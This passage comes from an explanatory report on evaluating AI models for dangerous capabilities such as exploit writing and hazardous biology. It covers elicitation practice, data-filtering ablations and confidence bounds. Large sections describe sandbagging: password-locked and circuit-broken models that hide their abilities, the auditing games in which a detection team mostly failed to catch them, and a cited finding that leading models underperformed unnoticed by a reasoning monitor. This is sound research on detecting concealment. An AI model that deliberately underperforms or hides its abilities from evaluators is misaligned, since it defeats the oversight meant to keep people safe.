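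OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even this training did not bring gpt-oss to the High level in either field. For biology, the comparison with o3 supports that conclusion fairly well. The hacking result is a weaker guide to the worst case because, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge, their scaffold was basic and their training set was small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software.

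CyberFactory shows how much a model may gain from better training data. In August 2026, Yang and colleagues described turning publicly known flaws in real software into training tasks that a program could check. GLM 5.2 worked through the tasks with an expert procedure in its prompt, and the researchers kept only the runs that passed the checks. They then trained Qwen 3.5, a model with 397 billion weights, to imitate those runs. The resulting model, OpenAegis, solved 58.1% of CyberGym tasks in a single attempt, compared with 29.6% for Qwen 3.5. Both had the same scaffold and an hour per task. OpenAegis also beat two larger general models, GLM 5.2 (43.3%) and Kimi K2.7 (51.7%).

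This result shows that one disappointing training run is weak evidence of a limit on what a model can do. It came from a different model and test than OpenAI's, so it does not show that gpt-oss could have improved as much. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives some mundane reasons why fine-tuning may fail to bring out an ability. The training may need more examples than it gets, or the model may do better with its own methods than by copying a human's.

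A successful run raises the opposite problem, because the training may have taught the model a capability it didn't have before. Qwen 3.5 may already have known enough to reproduce most of those flaws, and learned only to work methodically and check its results. Or it may have learned new things about how software fails from the solved examples. OpenAegis followed the expert procedure without being told to, which fits the first explanation. But the researchers adjusted all of the model's weights over three passes through the data, using 256 GPUs, which is enough to teach a model a good deal.

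The training tasks and CyberGym also come partly from the same public collections of flaws. An evaluator would want evidence that the training data contained no test tasks, or close copies of them, before treating the improvement as a gain in general skill.

One simple check would be to give the original Qwen 3.5 the expert procedure and 20 tries at each task. If it solved 55% of the tasks at least once, the training would mostly have made an existing ability more reliable. If it stayed near 30%, it would be more likely that the training taught a new ability, though settling the question would require controlled training experiments. The distinction is important for working out whether earlier training on ordinary code had already given Qwen this ability. It matters little to a decision about releasing the weights, since an attacker could do the same training.

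### Published guidance and a checklist

METR's guidelines recommend improving the prompts, tools and training on a set of practice tasks, then running the final test on separate ones. The evaluator treats failures differently according to their cause:

- Spurious failures, such as crashes, refusals and formatting errors, have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. The evaluator should correct them even during the final test, or count the run as a success.
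- Real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult concept, have no obvious fix. The evaluator should try to reduce them on the practice tasks, then let any in the final test stand.
- Trade-offs have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens, for example. The evaluator can fix these during practice and accept the remainder, or correct them in the final test as well.

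Counting a spoiled run as a success keeps broken software from making a dangerous model look safe. METR also asks evaluators to explain every imperfect run and to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to find one. METR described these guidelines as informed guesses that it had not yet tested in a full evaluation. One check it suggests is to try the procedure on a password-locked model, which shows a known ability only when given a secret phrase.

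Developers' own guidance tends to be less specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's commitment to use fine-tuning, teams of agents, better prompts and whatever tools maximise performance, with resources matched to those of likely attackers. It gives the company 75% on this criterion and says the company should say more about the resources it assumes attackers have. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a forum post listing good practices, says outside testers should at least get a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests and has no filters on its use.

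Someone reading a reported score can ask these questions:

1. How many tokens, turns, hours and attempts did the model have? Without these figures, a low score is hard to interpret.
2. Was the score still rising at the limit? If so, it is a lower bound.
3. Did the evaluators try more than one prompt and scaffold, and choose between them on practice tasks? A much higher score on the practice tasks suggests that they fitted their methods too closely to those tasks.
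4. Does the model solve nearly all the easy tasks? If not, something is probably wrong with the set-up.
5. How many runs ended in refusals, crashes or formatting errors, and how did the evaluators count them? Be suspicious if excluding or repeating runs lowered the score.
6. Did anyone read the failed runs and explain them?
7. Did the model get the same feedback and number of tries that a real attacker could have?
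8. If the weights will be public, did the evaluators also fine-tune the model on the task, with enough good data to make a disappointing result informative?
9. Has another team tried to beat the score?

Beam's 27.9% on the biosecurity task does well on several of these. Reflection stated the limits of 1,000 messages and two and a half hours per attempt, reported that no attempt was a refusal, and examined how the model had worked. But the best of three attempts scored nearly twice the average, so more attempts might well have raised the best score. Neither the best score nor the average indicates what someone could achieve by training the public weights on the task.

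## Would the tests catch a concealed capability?

An evaluator can follow every item on that checklist, record a low score and still not know whether a hidden ability would have shown up. To find out, researchers plant one. They take a model that can do some task, train it to conceal the ability, and see which elicitation methods recover it without using the key. Because the researchers do have the key, they know what score a good method should reach. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, express the result as a share of the hidden gap:

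recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (unlocked score − locked score)

If a model scores 20% when locked and 70% when unlocked, a method that gets it to 60% has recovered 80% of what was hidden.

An evaluation's failure to find a planted ability is more informative than a success. *Password-locked models*, an early forum post on the idea, argues that if an evaluation misses the planted ability, a capable enough deceptive model could also appear much weaker than it is. Finding the planted ability probably does not rule this out, because the same method may still miss other abilities.

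### Password-locked models

The first thorough test came from Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained models with about 7 billion weights on prompts containing a password, paired with good answers, and prompts without one, paired with answers from a much weaker model. Each trained model then performed well with the password and poorly without it. They did this for programming, mathematics, explaining errors in code, and multiple-choice questions on general knowledge. They used separate problems for locking the models, eliciting the hidden capability, and the final test.

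For tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good solution, repeated many times, often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter contains little information and is easy to memorise. On code errors, the models never got back to their unlocked level. They had learned that skill through reinforcement learning, and their unlocked answers were better than the reference answers used to elicit it.

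The quality of the examples mattered more than the number. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often stayed well below their unlocked scores, no matter how many examples were used. This matters for real assessments because Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities partly by fine-tuning it on an earlier Claude's answers.

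Unlocking usually spread from one subject to another. Training on 512 mathematics problems of one type worked about as well as training on all types, and unlocking still spread a good deal when each subject had its own password. But training on a subject that had never been locked did little to unlock the ones that had. An evaluator who fine-tunes only on safe tasks that the model already performs at full ability could therefore leave a dangerous ability hidden.

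Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where nobody can supply good answers but someone can recognise them. In one version, the model attempted 640 problems per round, and they trained it on the best 64 attempts. Over 50 rounds, this recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining code errors. It did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a model with 1 billion weights that could hardly solve any problems. Reinforcement learning recovered nothing from a model locked to produce random text.

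A model that still solves 10% of problems will produce about 64 correct answers in a round of 640, enough to fill the training set. A model that solves one problem in a thousand will produce no correct answers in 53% of rounds. If it solves just one, the other 63 answers in the training set will be wrong.

All these models had learned the ability before the lock was added, and fine-tuning often makes only shallow changes. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore trained some very small models on a toy task with the lock in place from the beginning. These models could still be unlocked, but doing so took two to four times as much data.

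### Concealment that is harder to undo

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues made the hidden ability harder to reach by adding circuit breaking to a password lock. Circuit breaking is further training that pushes the model's internal activity away from its normal pattern whenever the password is missing, so the lock affects more than the final choice of words. Taylor, Black and colleagues report in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) that fine-tuning could still elicit the hidden abilities. Steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity as it runs, failed on the circuit-broken models.

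In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (November 2026), Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues placed each of the same two kinds of lock on a base model and a chat-trained model from Mistral. They then compared several ways of recovering correct answers.

| Method | Password lock, base | Password lock, chat | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, chat |
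| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supplying the first words of the answer | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Random noise in the weights | 15.6% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

The last row shows the researchers' own method. Attention heads are the parts of a network that move information between positions in the text. Niyigaba and colleagues looked for heads whose activity became less connected to that of related heads when a model sandbagged, then trained small adjustments to only those heads. They used the model's behaviour with a supplied opening as a stand-in for honest behaviour, so they did not need the password.

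No method was best on all four models. Putting five examples in the prompt takes almost no effort and worked very well against both password locks, but it barely beat guessing on the circuit-broken models. Fine-tuning did surprisingly badly against the password locks. Niyigaba and colleagues used only four examples for fine-tuning in their main experiments. If they did the same here, the result fits the earlier finding that fine-tuning needs hundreds of examples for multiple-choice questions.

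Tan and colleagues compared four kinds of concealment in three models with 7 to 8 billion weights: telling the model to underperform, training it to underperform by fine-tuning, training it to do so by reinforcement learning, and circuit-breaking. For the first three, changing the internal activity along one direction at a single layer restored the ability in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%. This failed at every layer of the circuit-broken models. A second technique worked on those models, but it required inserting the model's stored record of having read a password.

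Both techniques start from examples of the model behaving honestly, and getting those examples from a password-locked model requires the password. They are therefore better for studying how concealment works than for discovering it.

### The auditing games

In the experiments so far, everyone knew which models were concealing a capability. Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, ran a contest in which the detection team did not know. A concealing team of three or four people prepared five models and chose the tests. Each sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test when given its password. The other models had to score within five points of the originals, but the concealing team could give them odd behaviors to attract suspicion.

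The detection team, also three or four people, had to estimate the probability that each model was sandbagging. To win, it needed to give every sandbagging model at least 90% and every innocent one at most 50%, with evidence a referee could follow. In a practice round with simpler models, it caught one of the two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other and raised no false alarms, but it did badly in the final round.

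| Model | What the concealing team had done | Estimate before training the models | Estimate after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cedar | Trained it to imitate a much smaller model on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Trained it to underperform on hacking challenges only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent, but switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
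| Yew | Innocent: a small model padded to look bigger | 95% | 95% |

After 160 person-hours without permission to train the models, the team was right only about Oak. It said "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar." With another 80 hours and permission to train, it corrected its verdicts on Cedar and Maple but abandoned its correct verdict on Oak, so it finished with two of the five right. The rules rewarded confidence, so the team probably exaggerated some of its estimates.

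Reading transcripts failed because Cedar's wrong answers looked like the smaller model's. The concealing team had trained Cedar to match that model's probabilities for every token. With Yew, the detection team was misled by its own expectations. Yew was a copy of a model the team had been given as a trustworthy reference, with extra layers that did nothing. Because it looked like a larger model, the team expected more from it and found its failures suspicious.

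Trying different prompts worked no better. The team used more than 16, including Bible verses and instructions to do badly, on the theory that only a sandbagging model would improve in response to irrelevant text. Models that weren't sandbagging often improved just as much, and some improved more than Cedar.

The best method was to fine-tune each model on a stronger model's correct solution to one test problem. This brought out everything Cedar was hiding. The team ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking challenges, but Taylor and colleagues later found that training on one solution raised Oak's score by 35 points. Giving Oak its password raised it by only 13, so the training must have drawn out or taught something besides the locked ability. The gain from fine-tuning is therefore a poor estimate of how much a model was hiding.

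Some models with no concealed capability improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on hard science questions, as did the trusted reference model on a set of reasoning tasks. The gains on noughts and crosses were very large, but the computer opponent always replied in the same way, so a model could win by copying the one example game it was shown.

Most of these gains show an evaluator who wants to know what a model can do that the first score was too low, whatever the reason. They would be false alarms only for someone trying to catch a model sandbagging. The noughts-and-crosses result is an exception, because copying one game shows no skill at playing. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers fine-tune on the dangerous-capability tests themselves, because this deals with both deliberate underperformance and ordinary poor elicitation.

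Training a model on one test was a less reliable way to recover its hidden ability on another. Training Cedar on one solved science question raised its hacking score by 17 points, because Cedar underperformed on almost every kind of task. The same training had no comparable effect on Oak, which concealed its ability on only one kind of task. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests recovered no hidden capability from either, and scores on most tests fell. Earlier researchers had succeeded with such training, but often with data much closer to the tests.

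The games involved ten models and one detection team, too few to estimate an error rate for any method. The AI Security Institute says the ten detection methods it tried had mixed success.

### Adding noise to the weights

Small random changes to a model's weights usually make it perform worse, but Tice and colleagues reported in 2024 that such changes can make a sandbagging model perform better. The theory is that the noise disrupts the concealment before it ruins the ability. They found this effect both in models told to underperform and in models fine-tuned to do so, and it appeared to separate sandbagging models from normal ones. The method would be convenient for evaluators because it needs no password and no solved examples.

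The usual measure is the improvement ratio, which is the best score at any noise level divided by the score without noise. Taylor and colleagues typically saw ratios of about 2 in models that had only been told to underperform. For Cedar and Oak, which had been trained to underperform, the ratio averaged 1.09 on tasks where they were sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where they performed well. That difference was statistically significant but far too small to show whether an individual model was sandbagging. Cedar's ratio reached 1.25 on two tests, but Cedar also improved with noise after being given its password.

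Part of any ratio above 1 may be luck, because the ratio uses the best of several scores. Suppose a model's true score is 50% and noise doesn't affect it. With five noise levels and 100 questions at each, the best score will average about 56%, for a ratio of 1.12. An evaluator needs many repeated runs to remove this effect, which are expensive on long hacking tasks.

Niyigaba and colleagues also found a difference between instructed and trained sandbagging. They told four models to underperform on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge. Noise raised the scores of three by 8, 10 and 19 points and lowered the fourth's by 6. But noise left the scores of the models with trained-in locks at 16% or below.

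One explanation is that noise makes a model worse at following instructions, including an instruction to fail. *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* reports this problem with training-based elicitation methods, which restored performance by making the model less likely to follow instructions in general, without making it averse to sandbagging. If noise works the same way, it is of little use for finding a side capability, since nobody has told the model to hide it.

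### Probes for deception

A probe might detect concealment from a model's internal activity. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues showed in 2025 that probes trained on simple examples of honesty and dishonesty could work surprisingly well in other situations. The detection team in the auditing games told each model to play an honest or a dishonest character, then trained similar probes on its internal activity as it processed true and false statements.

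The probes were right about Cedar. Their scores were high on many tests and fell when Taylor and colleagues later supplied the password. This was the best evidence the team had before it could train the models, but it did not trust the probes enough to act on it. This was partly because Baobab's double negatives repeatedly set off its probe, which the team noticed but had no clean way to correct for. Maple's scores also looked high compared with a small sample of ordinary conversation, though the difference disappeared when researchers later used a larger and more varied sample.

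Oak's probe was useless because its readings were no higher when Oak was sandbagging than when Oak had its password. The team knew not to rely on the probe because they had told Oak to underperform and seen that the probe did not respond. Any evaluator who uses a probe should run this check first, although a probe that passes may still miss concealment learned in training.

After the game, Taylor and colleagues trained probes on examples of sandbagging instead of general dishonesty. These did about as well as the first set, detecting Cedar on only some tests and missing Oak entirely. Niyigaba and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which probes' performance also varied between models and they generalized poorly from one type of deception to another.

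Even a perfect deception probe would miss most side capabilities. A model that can write exploits but fails because of a poor scaffold is not deceiving anyone, so the probe should find nothing. A low reading may help rule out deliberate underperformance, but it is not evidence that the model lacks the ability.

### From planted abilities to natural ones

In one respect, a natural side capability should be easier to find than a planted one, because usually nobody has concealed it. Cedar's makers trained it to imitate a weaker model convincingly, but a developer who trains a model to repair software has no reason to hide its skill at exploiting flaws. Better tools or more attempts may be enough to reveal that skill. If an elicitation method can work on a model trained to resist it, one might expect it to work at least as well on a model without that training.

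That argument assumes the evaluator has the same help as the researchers, who knew which ability to look for and what score to expect. A researcher who reaches 60% when the unlocked score is 70% can see that there is more to find, but an evaluator of a new model has no unlocked score to compare against and may stop at 30%.

The researchers also had good examples to train on. Greenblatt and colleagues used solutions from GPT-4 or correct answers that came with the problems, and Taylor and colleagues used solutions from Claude. For an ability that no earlier model had, there may be no stronger model to supply examples. Human experts might be able to write them, but Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable when a model's hidden ability exceeds the experts' own. Evaluators may also be unwilling to write correct answers to the most dangerous questions. The success of single-example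 training is therefore least relevant to the new or highly dangerous abilities that evaluators would most want to test for.

Reinforcement learning can work without examples, but the planted models were easier to unlock this way too. Greenblatt and colleagues first trained the weak model to attempt each task properly, so the locked model that imitated it usually made an attempt worth scoring. They had also trained the strong model on the task just before locking it, which may have made the hidden skill unusually easy to recover. A natural ability could depend on several skills that the model has never used together, in which case the model would almost never succeed by chance and reinforcement learning would have little or nothing to reward.

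The problem would be harder if the model itself deliberately concealed a capability. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) cites an experiment in which leading models underperformed 16% to 36% of the time without being caught by a monitor that read their written reasoning. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model able to recognise tests or training might also resist the fine-tuning that worked on their models.

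An evaluator can make a planted test more realistic by removing advantages that a real assessment wouldn't offer. Suppose the evaluator wants to know whether a model can write exploits but has no solved examples. A colleague could choose a harmless ability of similar length and difficulty, such as repairing programs in an obscure language, and lock it in one copy of the model but not another. The lock should be narrow, like Oak's, so that training on unrelated tasks won't undo it. The evaluator gets both copies without being told which is which. They have the same time and computing power as in the real assessment, and no solved repairs.

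If the locked copy scores 10%, the unlocked score is 50% and the evaluator reaches 25%, the evaluator has recovered 38% of the gap. If a procedure missed most of an ability known to be present, its failure to find another ability should not reassure anyone that the model lacks it. Dividing the real exploit score by 0.38 to correct it would be a mistake, though, because the two abilities may be hidden for different reasons.

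Greenblatt and colleagues used planted abilities partly because so few natural elicitation failures were known, but those few would make a useful second check. For example, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct played chess well when given a game in standard notation. An evaluator could ask someone who doesn't know this to find out how well the model plays. Nobody planted the ability or prepared a password for it, so that person would have to think of the right format, which is much closer to the problem of finding a side capability.

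## Finding which training caused the capability

Suppose a new coding model writes exploits far more often than the previous version. If a few thousand security exercises in the training data caused the rise, the developer can remove them and retrain the model with little loss of ordinary coding ability. If the model got better at exploits by learning to debug, removing the training responsible would also make it a poor coding model. The next model will probably be better at both debugging and writing exploits, so the developer will have to rely on safeguards and restricted access. The cause doesn't change how dangerous the current model is, so the developer can decide whether to release it before finding the cause.

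### From released models to controlled experiments

Comparing released models takes little effort, and it is often all an outsider can do. But two released models usually differ in size, data and training method at once, so comparing them can suggest what caused a capability but not test it. This is one reason outsiders could not settle whether Anthropic had trained Mythos Preview on attacks.

Comparing checkpoints from before and after a training stage is better, because both share the same earlier training. It shows whether a score rose during that stage, but one stage of reinforcement learning may mix coding, mathematics and web search, and any of them could be responsible. Elicitation also has to be equally thorough for both checkpoints.

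The developer can test a suspected cause directly by removing one kind of data and retraining from the same starting point, which is called an ablation. Other data should replace what was removed, because otherwise the second model also gets less training. An ablation measures what the data added to one mixture, and the same data might add much more or less to another. The developer can check whether one kind of data changes the effect of another by training four models: one with both kinds, one with each kind alone, and one with neither.

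### A two-by-two example

In a hypothetical experiment, a developer trains four copies of the same checkpoint: one with coding data, one with security data, one with both, and one with neither. Unrelated text replaces any omitted data, so all four copies get the same amount of training. The table shows how often each copy then writes a working exploit.

| | No security data | Security data |
| --- | --- | --- |
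| No coding data | 10% | 15% |
| Coding data | 25% | 50% |

- Coding data adds 15 points without security data (25 − 10) and 35 points with it (50 − 15). Its main effect is the average, 25 points.
- Security data adds 5 points without coding data (15 − 10) and 25 points with it (50 − 25), for a main effect of 15 points.
- The interaction is the difference between the two effects of coding data: 35 − 15 = 20 points.

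Someone who ran only ablations on the full mixture would find that removing security data lowers the score by 25 points and removing coding data lowers it by 35. These drops add up to 60 points, although the total gain was only 40, because both include the 20 points that appear only when the model gets both kinds of data.

Leaving out the security data would cut the rate of working exploits from 50% to 25%. The remaining rise, from 10% to 25%, came from coding data alone, so the developer could not remove that rise without giving up the target skill.

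Some interaction can appear even if the model learns nothing extra from combining the two kinds of data. If each kind improves a separate step of an attack, their effects multiply. Coding data multiplies the score by 2.5 and security data by 1.5, so a model trained on both should score 37.5%. That would explain 7.5 of the 20 points of interaction, leaving 12.5 to explain.

Scores also vary between training runs that differ only in their random starting points. If that variation has a standard deviation of 4 points, each main effect has a standard error of 4 points and the interaction has one of 8. The 95% range for the interaction is then about 4 to 36 points. Training each version four times would halve these errors, but few developers could afford sixteen runs of a large model. They could use a smaller model, which might be unable to write exploits, or repeat only the last stage of training,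 which would miss a cause in an earlier stage.

### What an ablation of security training found

Comparing finished models can give a very different answer from an ablation. In *MiST*, Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026) adapted Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-weight base model, to computer security. They first trained it on 976 million tokens in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training. Most of these tokens were synthetic text that another model had written from vulnerability records, threat reports and similar documents. They then fine-tuned the model on conversations and instructions.

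The model that Ovadia and colleagues mid-trained and then fine-tuned averaged 62.4% on 13 security tests, compared with 48.6% for the ordinary Qwen3-8B. When they skipped the mid-training and kept the same fine-tuning, the model scored 57.6%. Mid-training therefore added 4.8 of the 13.8 points, and the other 9 came from differences between their fine-tuning and the post-training that Qwen3-8B had received. Someone who compared only the first two models could credit mid-training with the whole difference.

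The 4.8 points measure only what mid-training added, not the effect of all the security data, because security conversations made up 23% of the fine-tuning tokens in both versions. The version without mid-training also got less training overall.

The form of the data also mattered. Ovadia and colleagues trained another copy on about twice as much raw security text, then gave it the same fine-tuning, and it did worse on nearly all the tests. A developer who attributes a gain to "security data" should therefore specify what kind.

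They also removed each of the four types of synthetic text in turn. The score fell by 1.4 to 2.8 points each time, and the four losses add up to 8.0 points, again more than the total gain. The types of text may work better together, as in the invented example. Chance could also explain some of the excess. Each score is an average over five test runs, which does not show how much the scores would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

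A later experiment suggests that one training stage can change how much a model learns from the next. The researchers fine-tuned their security models and the ordinary Qwen models on pairs of flawed and repaired functions. The security models improved more at both sizes tested, 8 billion and 32 billion weights. Comparing checkpoints from before and after this fine-tuning would attribute the whole gain to it, although the earlier security training had apparently helped the model learn more from it.

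Security was the target skill in all of this work, so it illustrates a method but provides little evidence about capabilities gained as a side effect. The tests cover knowledge and analysis, but Ovadia and colleagues did not test whether the model could carry out a long attack with tools.

### Beam's missing twin

According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection excluded operational offensive-cyber content from Beam's training data, including collections of exploits, malware source code and attackers' methods. The company then tested Beam on 50 private hacking challenges, allowing up to 1,000 commands for each.

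Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the 21 medium ones. Each model solved between one and six of the 14 hard challenges, and Beam solved the second most. It failed the single expert challenge. The two best models solved 31 of the 50 challenges. In a separate assessment by the testing company Irregular, Beam's average success rate ranged from 43% to 60% across categories of short task, and it completed none of the long attack scenarios.

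These scores show that Beam could exploit many straightforward flaws despite the exclusion. Beam trained heavily on software engineering and command-line work, which could have taught it the necessary skills. The exclusion may also have been incomplete, since Reflection does not mention hacking when it describes its pretraining filters.

Nobody can measure the effect of the exclusion without a second model trained the same way except for the exclusion. The same is true of Anthropic's attempt to hold back Opus 4.7's hacking skill.

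A twin would also need the same refusal training and scaffold, since Reflection trained Beam to refuse harmful hacking requests and used a scaffold it had not tuned for security. Beam solved only 9 of the 14 easy challenges, while most of the other models solved all or nearly all of them. That is odd for a model that did so well on the hard challenges, and refusals or the scaffold may have lowered its score.

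Reflection could still build a partial twin by repeating the last stages of training from a late checkpoint with the excluded content put back. This would cost much less than retraining Beam from the beginning, but it would not measure the effect of leaving that content out of pretraining.

### Filtering as a causal test

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained such twins from scratch for hazardous biology. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The strong filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178, which removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of those in a shorter final stage. The weak filter did the same in pretraining, but in the final stage a second model reviewed the flagged documents, and the filter removed only 5.0% of the documents. To keep the number of tokens equal, the researchers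 trained the filtered models on some of the remaining text more than once.

O'Brien and colleagues tested hazard-related knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP. Always picking the longest answer to these questions would score 46%, so the researchers dropped the ones that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, the model rated each answer without seeing the others. Random guessing would score about 25% on either version.

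| Model | Hazard questions, options visible | Hazard questions, answers rated separately | Average of four general tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Filtering lowered the second version's score to about chance and left general ability largely intact. Because the models had the same design and amount of training, this is good evidence that the removed documents had supplied most of the knowledge. That knowledge may not have come only from the hazardous documents, though, because the strong filter also removed a lot of ordinary science. In a check of the word list, only 44% of the documents it flagged were about the target subject.

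Filtering out individual tokens instead of whole documents can isolate the cause better. Rathi and Radford (2026) did this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They give the example of GPT-2, an early language model that picked up some French from phrases scattered through English documents. A filter that judged whole documents would probably have kept those phrases.

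Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. To predict medical text as well as their largest model with document filtering, an unfiltered model would need about 30 times less computing. To match their largest model with token removal, it would need over 7,000 times less. That token-removal model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Its biology scores fell slightly, and its scores in other subjects did not noticeably change.

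Both studies needed a separate training run for each version. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used knowledge localisation, which confines a subject to a small part of the network, to get two versions from one run. They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and reserved a few units in every layer for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology could change only those units. Setting the units to zero after training removed much of the model's knowledge of biology, so the researchers could compare the model with and without those units.

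Localisation can also work with imperfect labels. In a smaller experiment with English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled. Most of what the model learned from the unlabelled Spanish still went into the part reserved for Spanish. With up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, the rest of their largest model learned only as much as it would have from 0.5% to 2% of the unlabelled text.

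But localisation slowed the Wikipedia model's general learning by about 5%, so the two versions only approximate the models that ordinary training would have produced with and without biology. The models were also far too small to test for dangerous abilities.

### Facts and skills

Filtering training data works fairly well for facts that appear in a limited set of documents. A model that never reads about a particular virus can't easily work out its properties from unrelated text, but it can pick up a tendency to be rude from almost anywhere. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is why filtering succeeded for hazardous biology when earlier attempts to filter out toxic text had not reliably made models safer.

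The filtered models could still use information supplied to them. When O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer to a biology question, the models did well. An assistant with web search could often find such a passage, though its user might be able to find it too.

Exploit writing is harder to filter out because it depends heavily on harmless abilities such as reading code, debugging and keeping track of a long task. A programming lesson on how computers manage memory might teach a model more about exploits than a newspaper report of a hack, but a filter for security topics would keep the lesson and discard the report. Rathi and Radford acknowledge this general problem. Their filter looked for text about medicine, but ideally it would have looked for any text that improved the unwanted ability.

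The three filtering experiments measured how well models answered questions or predicted text, and none tested a skill of this kind. The closest evidence comes from Beam and from Claude Opus 5, which became much better at writing exploits even though Anthropic says it left cyber tasks out of the training. In the two-by-two experiment, the score with coding data but no security data would measure this problem directly.

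### Revealing an ability or teaching it

Fine-tuning a model until it succeeds does not show whether the model had the ability beforehand. One way to find out is to compare how much training it needed with how much a model known to lack the ability needs.

Shilov and colleagues made this comparison for biology. They tested filtering, localisation and RMU, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity on a chosen subject. They then fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology articles as well as an unfiltered model did.

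| How the researchers removed biology | Fine-tuning steps to recover | Biology tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unlearning after training (RMU) | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million |
| Localisation | 350 | 92 million |

The unlearned model needed only 14% as much biology text as the most strictly filtered one, so most of its knowledge had probably survived. The localised model seems much closer to actually lacking the knowledge. But it was also slightly worse in general, which may have slowed its learning. To allow for this, Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models that they had stopped training early, at the same general performance. In the later stages of fine-tuning, the localised model recovered about as fast as one trained with the weaker filter.

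The shape of the learning curve is also evidence, because a steep early drop in errors suggests that training is uncovering something the model already had. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, the unlearned model at first predicted medical text much worse than the filtered models did, so an evaluator who looked only at the first score would have judged it the least capable. After a little fine-tuning, its errors fell steeply, while the filtered models improved gradually.

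The comparison depends heavily on the reference model. Rathi and Radford's largest unlearned model needed 67% as many tokens to recover as the document-filtered model, but only 8% as many as the one with token removal. An evaluator who had only the document-filtered model for comparison might conclude that unlearning had removed most of the knowledge. But that model had probably learned some medicine from fragments the filter missed.

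Training on unrelated text is a useful check because it should teach the model little or nothing about the subject. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia articles, which quickly undid circuit breaking in an unfiltered model but did not improve the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. If an ability returns after such training, the model almost certainly had it already. The model may still have the ability even if it does not return, as Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models did.

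Scores can also rise without any gain in knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wrote false versions of the biology papers, hoping a model trained on them would become harder to teach. Training on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores instead. The researchers suspect the papers made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit patterns in the questions. An evaluator can check for this by training one copy of the model on correct material and another on false material of the same kind. If both improve equally, the test is probably measuring something other than knowledge.

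When a skill is built from ordinary parts, even a good reference model may not show which training caused it. Suppose a coding model writes working exploits in half its attempts after fine-tuning on 200 worked examples, while a version trained without coding data needs 2,000 examples to do as well. The coding data may already have taught the model to write exploits, and the examples only made it more reliable. Or the coding data may have taught only the separate parts of the skill, and the examples taught the model to combine them. CyberFactory's large gains are ambiguous in the same way. Testing the model repeatedly before it is fine-tuned on the examples settles the question only if some attempts succeed. Even 3 working exploits in 500 attempts would show that the model could already combine the parts.

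## What a negative result is worth, and what to watch after release

A model that fails a dangerous task a hundred times may still be able to do it. Doctors have the same difficulty ruling out rare complications. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 discussion by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who warned that seeing no events does not show that the risk is zero. But repeated failures do put an upper limit on how often the model could succeed.

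### What a run of failures rules out

If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After 30 failures the limit is 9.5%, and after 100 it is 3%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer, a shortcut known as the rule of three. According to *R-BED* (2026), it takes 29, 299 and 2,995 failures to bring the limit below 10%, 1% and 0.1%, respectively.

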